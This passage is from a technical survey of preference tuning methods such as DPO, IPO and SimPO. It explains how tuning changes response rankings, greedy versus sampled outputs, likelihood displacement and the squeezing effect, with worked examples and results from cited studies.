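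The same reasoning applies to a behaviour with many wordings if every response that shows it has the same reward advantage over every response that does not. With an advantage of 0.85, which again corresponds to 70% of raters preferring the behaviour, its log-odds rise by $0.85/\beta$ on every prompt. On prompts that come down to a choice between two tokens, the greedy response changes at $\beta = 1$ only if the behaviour's probability before tuning was between 0.30 and 0.50. At $\beta = 0.1$ the range is 0.0002 to 0.50. The sampled rate rises on every prompt at either value of $\beta$.

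Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove a similar condition for rankings of several responses under a family of related losses. The optimum ranks all the responses correctly if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the reference model's bias between each pair of adjacent responses in the ranking.

### How far the loss has to fall

A small $\beta$ makes flips easy at the optimum, but it also makes the optimum hard to reach. The DPO loss for one pair, with the reference model's part written separately, is

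$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} + c\right]\right)$$

The model in training ranks the pair correctly when the logarithm in the brackets is at least zero, so that the whole bracket is at least $c$. The loss falls as the bracket grows. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

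Every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the thresholds are:

| c | Reference model's ranking | Loss at or below which the ranking is correct |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | better response 7.4 times as probable | 0.798 |
| 0 | tie | 0.693 |
| 2 | worse response 7.4 times as probable | 0.598 |
| 20 | worse response 485 million times as probable | 0.127 |

The loss has to fall by 14% when $c = 2$ and by 82% when $c = 20$. Whole responses easily reach a $c$ of 20. Two responses of 100 tokens do so if their tokens have typical probabilities of 0.50 and 0.41. So do two responses that are alike except that the better one has 20 extra tokens, each with a probability of 0.37. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones.

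The loss can fall a long way without the better response becoming more probable than the worse one. If training reduces the loss to 0.30 on the pair with $c = 20$, the odds of the better response improve by a factor of about 36,000, but the worse response is still about 13,000 times as probable as the better one.

DPO does not give such pairs more weight either. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight of each pair in a training step is $\sigma(\beta[s(y_l) - s(y_w)])$, where $s$ is the log-ratio of the model in training to the reference model. They describe this as giving more weight to pairs that the model orders incorrectly, by which they mean pairs that the implicit reward $\beta s(y)$ orders incorrectly. This reward measures change since the start of training, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whether $c$ is 20 or −20. By the time the pair with $c = 20$ flips, its weight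 has dropped to 0.12.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction. Ratios to the reference model can improve even while both responses become less probable.

SimPO, a variant of DPO, removes the dependence on $c$ by dropping the reference model from the loss. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that this makes the ranking in the loss agree with the ranking at generation time, which DPO often fails to do. SimPO also requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin $\gamma$. The model ranks a pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most $\log(1 + e^{\gamma})$, which is the same threshold for every pair. However, the agreement between the rankings holds only when responses are ranked by average log-probability per token, and neither greedy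 nor sampled decoding chooses responses that way.

### Rankings before and after tuning

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The evaluator feeds both texts to the model and reads off their probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for released models on a sample of 1,000 pairs from each dataset, using both raw and length-normalised probabilities. The datasets included HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' judgements, and Alpaca Farm, which has several human votes per pair.

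The table shows three models before and after tuning. The DPO versions started from Tulu-2-7B and Zephyr-7B-SFT. For the chat version of Llama 2, the table uses the base model in place of the reference model.

| Models | HH-RLHF test, raw | HH-RLHF test, normalised | Alpaca Farm, raw | Alpaca Farm, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B → with DPO | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% | 41.9% → 42.1% | 53.2% → 53.4% |
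| Zephyr-7B-SFT → with DPO | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% | 41.5% → 42.1% | 54.5% → 54.3% |
| Llama-2-7B → chat | 46.3% → 46.2% | 52.1% → 52.0% | 42.1% → 40.2% | 53.0% → 53.4% |

Every figure changes by less than 2 points, and with 1,000 pairs the standard error of a single figure is about 1.6 points. The raw figures are below 50% largely because raters tend to prefer longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability.

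These models may never have trained on these pairs, so Chen and colleagues also ran the training themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and then applied DPO, with three random seeds per model. To see how the rankings changed, they followed 1,000 pairs from the training data and sorted them by whether the reference model and the model in training ranked each pair correctly.

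In the Pythia run described in most detail, DPO had flipped fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest, which is when a developer would normally stop training. The loss fell mostly because the margin grew on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The pattern recurred in the other two models, but all the runs used one dataset, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters.

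Chen and colleagues estimated how much better the models could have done by applying the tuned-odds formula to Alpaca Farm, whose multiple votes give an estimate of $\alpha$. They did not know $\beta$ for every released model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. At the median value, a model at the optimum would rank between 93% and 99% of pairs correctly by raw probability, compared with 40% to 42% for the tuned models.

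The size of that gap is uncertain. Chen and colleagues count a unanimous vote as odds of 999 to 1, so at $\beta = 10$ the formula multiplies a pair's odds by at most 2. Yet the lowest idealised accuracy for Tulu's DPO version is 91%, although its reference model ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. For about half of all pairs, the reference model would have to make the worse response more likely than the better one, but less than twice as likely, which is hard to believe for whole responses.

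But a large gap remains at realistic values of $\beta$. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.01 as Zephyr's official setting. At that value, even a three-to-one vote can overcome a $c$ of 110.

Haldar and colleagues tested newer models. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on rankings of five responses to the same prompt, using a reward model's scores and keeping only rankings with clear score gaps between neighbouring responses. They used $\beta = 0.1$ and five seeds, and tested on 369 held-out prompts using length-normalised probabilities. With PL-DPO, an extension of DPO to rankings, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 48.6% to 52.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 68.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Tuning therefore corrected about 7% of the wrongly ranked pairs in the smaller model and 2% in the larger, after subtracting pairs that became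 wrongly ranked. The losses that Haldar and colleagues introduced corrected more, up to 16% and 6%.

Slow training is one reason real models depart from the formula. Another is that the formula assumes a model can adjust the probability of each response separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a toy model with three responses, whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is the only adjustable number. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers that of the second. With 50 comparisons of one pair and 5 of each other pair, DPO put the responses in the wrong order and reduced the average reward. With 10 comparisons of each pair, it did neither. A large network can adjust its probabilities far more freely, but its responses still share the same parameters.

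### From ranked pairs to the greedy output

DPO rarely flips the model's ranking of the pairs it trains on, but this does not imply that it leaves most greedy outputs unchanged, because the model's greedy output is usually neither of the two texts in the pair.

Suppose the better response has probability 0.02 under the reference model and the worse one 0.10, while a third response, G, has 0.40. The remaining 0.48 belongs to other responses. Let the rewards be 2, 0, 1 and 0, and let $\beta = 1$. The optimum is then:

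| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Worse response | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| G | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| All others | 0 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The model now ranks the better response in the pair above the worse one, and ranking accuracy counts this as a success. If each response is a single token, greedy decoding returns G both before and after tuning, even though 73% of raters would prefer the better response to G. The better response has to become more probable than G to be the greedy output, and the pair in the dataset contains no information about G.

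Conversely, tuning can change the greedy response while the two responses in the dataset stay in the same order. A $c$ of 20 may be the sum of many small differences between tokens. If tuning changes the most probable token at one early position, the greedy text can differ from there on.

Haldar and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. Besides ranking fixed responses, they had each tuned model answer 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, under greedy decoding. A language model then compared the answers with those of the untuned model. Their figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

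| Training loss | Fixed pairs in the right order | Greedy answers that beat the untuned model's |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.6% | – |
| PL-DPO | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 58.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 56.6% | 70.1% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 55.4% | 81.2% |

If identical answers count as half a win, a win rate of 81.2% means the greedy answer changed on at least 62% of the instructions. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose by only 7 percentage points. Training started from a base model without instruction tuning, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Even so, the small change in rankings would have been a poor guide to how much the greedy answers changed.

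Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, addresses the missing third response by generating the reference model's greedy answer to every training prompt and penalizing its probability. The penalty applies only while the model in training gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.8% with plain DPO to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B. These results use the best settings from a search scored on the same benchmark, which makes the method look better. One of the three forms of penalty did slightly worse than plain DPO. The greedy answer is also not always bad, and Sun leaves open how to tell which answers should be penalized.

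Ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text can also move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate in Pythia 2.8B during DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 generated responses against the reference model's. Both measures rose early in training. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

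Chen and colleagues then trained versions of the model with the reference model's part of the loss multiplied by factors from 0 to 2. At factors of 1.25 and above, the two measures moved in the same direction. The researchers suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model learned in pre-training, but they did not test this.

Liu and colleagues found that DPO gave better results when they changed its loss to put less weight on pairs that the implicit reward orders incorrectly, and worse results when they put more weight on them. With less weight, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 54.7%, against 48.2% with standard DPO. This bears only indirectly on the flips discussed above, because the implicit reward starts out equal for both responses in every pair, including pairs where the model's own probabilities are badly wrong.

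This supports the objection in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) that ranking accuracy ignores how likely the model is to produce either response. In the example with G, the two ranked responses together made up 12% of the reference model's outputs and 14% of the tuned model's, so the flip concerned texts that users would seldom see. Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for evaluating a model from preferences alone. First, if the model and its opponent each always give one fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's. Second, the score of a mixture of two models must be the average of their scores, weighted by how often each is used. They prove that only win rate, and variants of it that first rescale the preference probabilities, meet both requirements, while ranking accuracy fails the second.

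Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how training changes the model's probabilities, and do not recommend it as a measure of quality. The objection has less force against that use. Win rate still depends on the decoding rule. In Zhang and Ranganath's terms, a model under greedy decoding is a generator that always gives the same response to a prompt, and the same model under sampling is a different generator, so one set of weights has a separate win rate for each decoding rule.

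### Training on the model's own responses

If the problem is that training pairs omit what the model actually writes, one remedy is to sample the pairs from the model itself. The pairs then contain the model's likely responses, including the main alternatives to its top response. Chen and colleagues recommend this on-policy training, as well as training in several rounds.

Rare behaviours benefit less because fewer pairs contain one response with the behaviour and one without. If a behaviour has a probability of 1%, about 198 of 10,000 pairs sampled at $T = 1$ will contain this contrast. If the behaviour depends on a choice between two tokens and the developer samples at $T = 0.5$, only about 2 will. The decoding rule used to collect the data therefore helps determine which behaviours tuning can change at all.

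Several rounds of tuning can change the top response when one round cannot, provided the developer replaces the reference model with the latest model each time. In the example with odds of 1 to 20 and 70% of raters, one round at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds by 2.33. If every round reaches its optimum, the odds are still 1 to 1.6 after three rounds and 1.5 to 1 after four. The sampled rate rises in every round, but an evaluator who uses greedy decoding sees no change until the fourth.

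The choice of pairs can even determine which response becomes most probable. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this mainly for IPO, a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. At IPO's optimum, each response gains probability according to its average chance of beating the responses in the sample. Suppose the reference model gives three responses the same probability. Raters prefer response 1 to responses 2 and 3 by 55% to 45% each, but prefer response 2 to response 3 by 95% to 5%.

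If the developer samples the three responses equally often, response 1 wins 53% of its comparisons on average and response 2 wins 63%, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. Response 2 then becomes the most probable, even though a majority prefers response 1 to it. If response 3 makes up only 5% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, response 1 wins 53% and response 2 wins 50%, so response 1 becomes the most probable. Such reversals cannot happen when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because IPO then ranks the responses correctly however they are sampled.

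The same paper proves that training in rounds, where each model supplies the data and the reference for the next, can oscillate without settling if preferences are cyclic (raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). If preferences are consistent, aggressive updates can instead push the model towards giving a single response almost every time.

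## How preference tuning concentrates probability and moves it to other responses

Tuning can push a model towards giving one response almost every time without changing which response it ranks first. A behaviour may then become more common in samples only because the model already favoured it. It may also become more common because tuning moved probability to responses that annotators never compared. Neither change requires the model to reverse its ranking of the two responses in a training pair, and DPO seldom causes such a reversal.

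### Sharpening and temperature

Suppose tuning only doubles every logit. In a choice between two tokens, this doubles the log-odds, so it squares the odds. A behaviour with probability 0.60 has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2.25 to 1, and its sampled rate rises to 0.69. A behaviour at 0.40 falls to 0.31. The order of the tokens stays the same, so the greedy output does not change.

If a reference model shows the behaviour with probability 0.60 on 80 prompts and 0.40 on another 20, doubling the logits raises the sampled rate from 56% to 61.5% and leaves the greedy rate at 80%. With the proportions reversed, the sampled rate falls from 44% to 38.5%. The sign of the gap between the greedy and sampled rates depends only on what the reference model already tended to do.

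Sampling at $T = 0.5$ also doubles every logit, because it divides each one by 0.5. The tuned model at $T = 1$ is therefore the same text generator as the reference model at $T = 0.5$. If tuning multiplies every logit by $a$, then

$$P^{\text{tuned}}_{T}(v) = \frac{e^{a z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{a z_u/T}} = P^{\text{ref}}_{T/a}(v)$$

The match is exact at every step, so it is also exact for whole texts. The mathematics results of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues come close to this match, with their untrained model scoring almost as well at $T = 0.25$ as the trained one did at $T = 1$.

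Real tuning differs from a change in temperature, which would require the factor $a$ to be the same at every position of every prompt. If a model becomes much more confident about refusals but not about recipes, no single temperature matches it. Real tuning also sometimes changes the top token, which temperature never does.

Tuning that favours a behaviour adds to its log-odds, whereas sharpening multiplies them. Doubling the log-odds takes probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99. Adding enough to make the odds four times as large takes the same probabilities to 0.31, 0.80 and 0.97. The difference is clearest for a prompt at 0.50, which sharpening leaves unchanged.

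Because the RLHF objective rewards whole responses, it can change the greedy output without changing how responses rank by probability. Suppose the reward of each response equalled $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that raters preferred responses that were likelier under the reference model. The optimum $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ would then be $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2$, rescaled. This sharpens the distribution over whole responses, which is different from sampling at $T = 0.5$. In the earlier example, one first token has a single certain continuation and the other has a hundred equally likely ones. Squaring makes the token with the certain continuation the likelier one, so greedy decoding would switch to it.

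The way developers collect comparisons can cause sharpening. In their analysis of IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that under certain preference structures, sampling more of the better responses widens the gaps between them without changing their order. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and −3, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. If the developer samples them equally often, IPO's optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the best response 4.8 times as likely as the second-best. If the bad response makes up only 10% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, the best becomes 8.1 times as likely. This happens because both good responses beat the bad one almost every time, so comparisons with it barely separate them. A model that supplies its own training pairs sharpens itself in this way, because it mostly produces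 responses to which it already gives high probability.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between two responses and on nothing else. The two tuned models below are invented, and with $\beta = 0.1$ both have a loss of 0.58 on this pair:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, version 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
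| Tuned, version 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

In version 2, the preferred response's probability has halved. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls during training, but the average log-probability of the preferred responses ends lower than it started. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred response.

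This can happen even though the tuned-odds formula fixes the probability of every response at the optimum, because the formula assumes that the data determine every response's reward. A typical dataset has only one pair per prompt and contains no information about the 0.84.

Papers do not always use "displacement" as Razin and colleagues define it. *ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in a vision-language model because the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose early in DPO and then dropped to about +2. A positive implicit reward means that a response is still more probable than under the reference model, so this drop was not yet displacement by their definition.

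### The gradient, step by step

That the loss permits displacement does not explain why training produces it. One step of gradient descent on a single pair moves the parameters in the direction

$$w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $w$ is $\beta$ times the pair's weight from the previous section, so it shrinks as the margin grows. The step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, both with weight $w$. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the text before it, so the pushes apply to each token's log-probability.

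Now suppose that every logit could move freely. Pushing token $v$ down with strength $\delta$ lowers its logit by $\delta(1 - p_v)$ and raises the logit of every other token $u$ by $\delta p_u$. Pushing a token up does the reverse. At a position where both responses have the same preceding text, the two pushes together raise the preferred token's logit by $\delta$ and lower the rejected token's by $\delta$. Their effects on all other tokens cancel, so the preferred token's probability must rise.

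Displacement therefore requires another factor. One possibility is that the two texts soon diverge, so the pushes no longer act at the same position. Another is that logits cannot move independently because tokens share parameters.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. After the preferred and rejected responses diverge, training only pushes down the rejected token at each position in the rejected response. Every other token's logit then rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most probable one gains most. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the rejected option always loses probability and the most probable remaining option always gains it.

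Four tokens are enough to show it. The table applies one large push, $\delta = 1$, to an unlikely token and, for comparison, to the likeliest:

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Token A gained ten percentage points. D started at only 1%, so nearly all of the gain came from B and C, which nobody had rejected. If tuning lowers A's probability instead, the lost probability spreads over the other tokens.

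A network shares its parameters across texts, so the shift towards A also happens at similar positions in the preferred response, and the preferred token loses probability wherever it is a B or a C. Ren and Sutherland expect the damage to be worst when the pairs come from people or from another model, because the rejected response is then often one the model being trained would almost never write. They give this as one reason on-policy pairs tend to work better.

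The weight $w$ shrinks too slowly to stop the push in time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is still about 40% of its starting value when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 14.

To test the account in real models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. For 500 of the training prompts, they wrote extra responses, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected ones, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of every response by teacher-forced scoring. The margin between preferred and rejected responses kept growing, but every type of response they tracked, including the preferred ones, eventually lost probability. Rephrasings of preferred responses fell more slowly than rephrasings of rejected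 ones.

The missing probability moved to what they call the argmax response. At each position of the preferred response, they gave the model the text up to that point and took the probability of whichever token was now most likely, then added up the logarithms. Over eight epochs of DPO, the sum rose from −113 to −63. If the responses had 100 tokens, the typical top token's probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

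Each token in this sequence is the model's top choice given the annotators' preferred response up to that point, even where the model would have written something else, whereas ordinary greedy decoding continues from the model's own earlier choices. The top tokens therefore need not form a sentence. Ren and Sutherland also pick the top tokens again at each measurement, so the sum can rise whether or not those tokens have changed. The result is good evidence that next-token distributions became more concentrated along these texts, but it doesn't show whether the model's greedy answers changed.

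*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M trained on HH-RLHF. Log-probability fell by 11.9 for preferred responses and 26.4 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.9 for the argmax response.

### Similar pairs

Razin and colleagues show that displacement also occurs when each response is a single token, so the texts cannot diverge partway through. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned the model briefly on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

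Their explanation is geometric. A model represents the text so far as a vector, gives each token a vector of its own, and computes the token's logit as the dot product of the two. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the text vector along the difference between the two token vectors. Suppose, in two invented dimensions, that "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−2, 1), which is further from "Yes" and more emphatic. "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), and this direction points towards "Yes". For every unit the text vector moves, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 3:

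| Units moved | "Yes" | "No" | "Never" | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Disagreement, T = 1 | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 95% | "No" |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 69% | "No" |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 23% | "Yes" |

The loss improves at every step as the model becomes less likely to disagree. After one unit, disagreement has dropped by 26 points under sampling but has not changed under greedy decoding. After two units, greedy decoding shows a complete reversal.

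Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the most notable gains were in lower-case "yes" and variants with a leading space. An evaluator who searches for the exact string "Yes" would report a collapse, but one who grades the meaning might find no gap.

Harmful shifts in probability matter more with long responses. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never".

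The model generated these pairs itself, so the rejected responses weren't improbable. On-policy data may prevent the squeezing that starts from unlikely responses, but two samples from a confident model tend to be similar, and that similarity also causes displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats squeezing and displacement as two names for one thing. It seems more useful to regard displacement as the outcome and squeezing as one of its causes.

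### Effects on greedy and sampled gaps

For a behaviour that depends on one choice between tokens, the changes described so far predict different combinations of gaps:

| Change | Sampled gap at T = 1 | Greedy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every logit grows by the same factor (two options) | Positive where the behaviour was above one half, negative where it was below | None |
| Squeezing into the top token | Positive if that token leads to the behaviour, otherwise usually negative | None |
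| Displacement to a response with the opposite meaning | Negative for the behaviour annotators preferred | None at first, then a full reversal |
| Displacement to another wording of the same behaviour | Little or none | None, though the text may change |

Squeezing can produce nearly the same distribution as sharpening. In the example with four tokens, pushing D down gave probabilities of 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002, while sampling the original distribution at $T = 0.71$ gives 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.002. These could hardly be distinguished by behaviour rates. Teacher-forced scores of the preferred and rejected responses can help distinguish them, because displacement lowers the preferred response's log-probability.

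A preferred response can lose log-probability even when the behaviour it shows becomes more common. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a filtered set of preference pairs, the preferred refusals still lost 27.7 units of log-probability on average, yet the refusal rate rose. The probability had presumably moved to other refusals. The harm from displacement therefore depends on how many of the other responses are acceptable. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), DPO tends to be harmful in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct.

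### Remedies

Razin and colleagues filter out pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. For each response, they add up the model's internal vectors across all positions. A pair's score is the dot product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum, and a high score means the responses are similar. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement perfectly, while the number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (normalised for length) prevented the loss of refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than the common alternative of adding a loss term that rewards the preferred response's probability.

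Discarding 95% of the data is a serious drawback, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps these pairs and controls how they enter training. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO outperformed both the added probability term and a penalty that applies when the preferred response's probability falls below its starting value.

Cho and colleagues explain why the added term is hard to tune. With the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, it pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so the training becomes mostly imitation. Their remedy, BDPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the tuned and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, lowering the rejected response's probability to zero can only halve the mixed value, so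 further decreases soon have little effect on the loss. They prove that, with this mixture, the preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability when training on a single pair whose loss falls at every step.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to make the rejected response less unlikely before DPO starts, by first fine-tuning on both responses. On Qwen1.5-1.8B this lost narrowly to the usual procedure before DPO. After four epochs of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the downward push itself once the rejected response's typical token probability falls below about 0.1. They compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, in units of log-probability relative to the model before DPO:

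| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO (ties implicit rewards to fixed targets) | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO (Mouiche and Bahi) | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Fine-tuning on both responses did not help the preferred ones here, but it did protect unrelated responses somewhat, which is part of what Ren and Sutherland had reported. One of the methods that most lowered the probability of the preferred responses also produced the largest margin, so a developer who watched only the margin would have picked that method.

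Other proposals change the optimiser or the penalty. Luo and colleagues trace squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and counter it by slightly perturbing the output layer at each step. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this made the preferred responses more probable and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty and derives a condition that any substitute must meet to resist displacement, but does not prove that meeting it is sufficient.

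### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

Sharpening is also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers in this area use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that training raises pass@1, but that the starting model overtakes the trained one once $k$ reaches the hundreds (recounted in Yang, 2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*). They concluded that the starting model could already produce any reasoning the trained model produces.

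An invented case shows how the curves can cross. Of four problems, strategy A solves three and strategy B solves only the fourth. The starting model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and training raises A to 95%. Pass@1 rises from 55% to 72.5%, but pass@8 falls from 99.5% to 83% because the trained model rarely uses B. If the strategy depends on one token, greedy decoding always picks A, so it solves three of the four problems both before and after training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that once strategies specialise in different problems, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt.

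*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a crossing for Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this decisive, but solving one fewer problem in a set of 30 would produce a drop of that size.

Yang's evidence is much broader. He compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, drawing eight answers per problem at $T = 0.6$. Part of the gain came from finishing within the token limit more often. In the 16 cases where the starting model nearly always finished, finishing more often added 0.2 points on physics problems and being right more often added 3.2. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points on any test set, after subtracting the reverse cases. But a model with a 5% chance per try fails all eight about two times in three, so the starting model could probably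 already solve some of these problems, which would strengthen Yang's conclusion.

By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on small solvable steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning that it previously lacked, and cites work in which pass@k rose substantially. Yang also mentions reports that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

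The two sides may partly be describing the same change. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.55 and a single wrong token the rest. It solves the problem in 0.25% of samples. If training raises the right token's probability to 0.90 at each step, it succeeds in 35% of samples. This looks like a new ability if we count solved problems, but only like sharpening if we inspect the steps. Greedy decoding would have solved the problem even before training. If the right token had started at 0.45 at each step, greedy decoding would have failed and sharpening would have lowered the sampled success rate. Training must therefore have changed the top tokens if the model then solves the problem reliably.

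Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and preference tuning may behave differently. But the mechanisms overlap. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several sampled answers against each other and makes the worse ones less likely.

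## Greedy and sampled scores of tuned models on quality and capability benchmarks

In experiments on summaries, programs and school mathematics, some tuned models lose almost half their score when sampling replaces greedy decoding, and others lose nothing. If tuning sharpens a model, most of its samples will resemble the greedy output, so its scores should depend less on the decoding rule. The experiments only partly confirm this prediction.

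### DPO and PPO at different temperatures

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, to tune the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from a version of GPT-J already trained on human-written summaries. GPT-4 then compared human summaries with those the tuned models generated at temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate held up much better than PPO's, which fell to about the level of the original GPT-J. An evaluator who tested PPO only at a high temperature might have concluded that the training had not improved the model.

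In a separate study, people chose between a summary that PPO wrote at temperature 0 and one from another source:

| Alternative to PPO at temperature 0 | Share of people who preferred the alternative |
|---|---|
| DPO, T = 0.25 | 58% |
| Starting model, before preference tuning, T = 0.25 | 43% |
| PPO, T = 1 | 17% |

PPO at $T = 1$ lost to the same model at $T = 0$ about five times out of six, while the starting model lost to PPO at $T = 0$ only 57% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 therefore reduced PPO's performance more than preference tuning had improved it.

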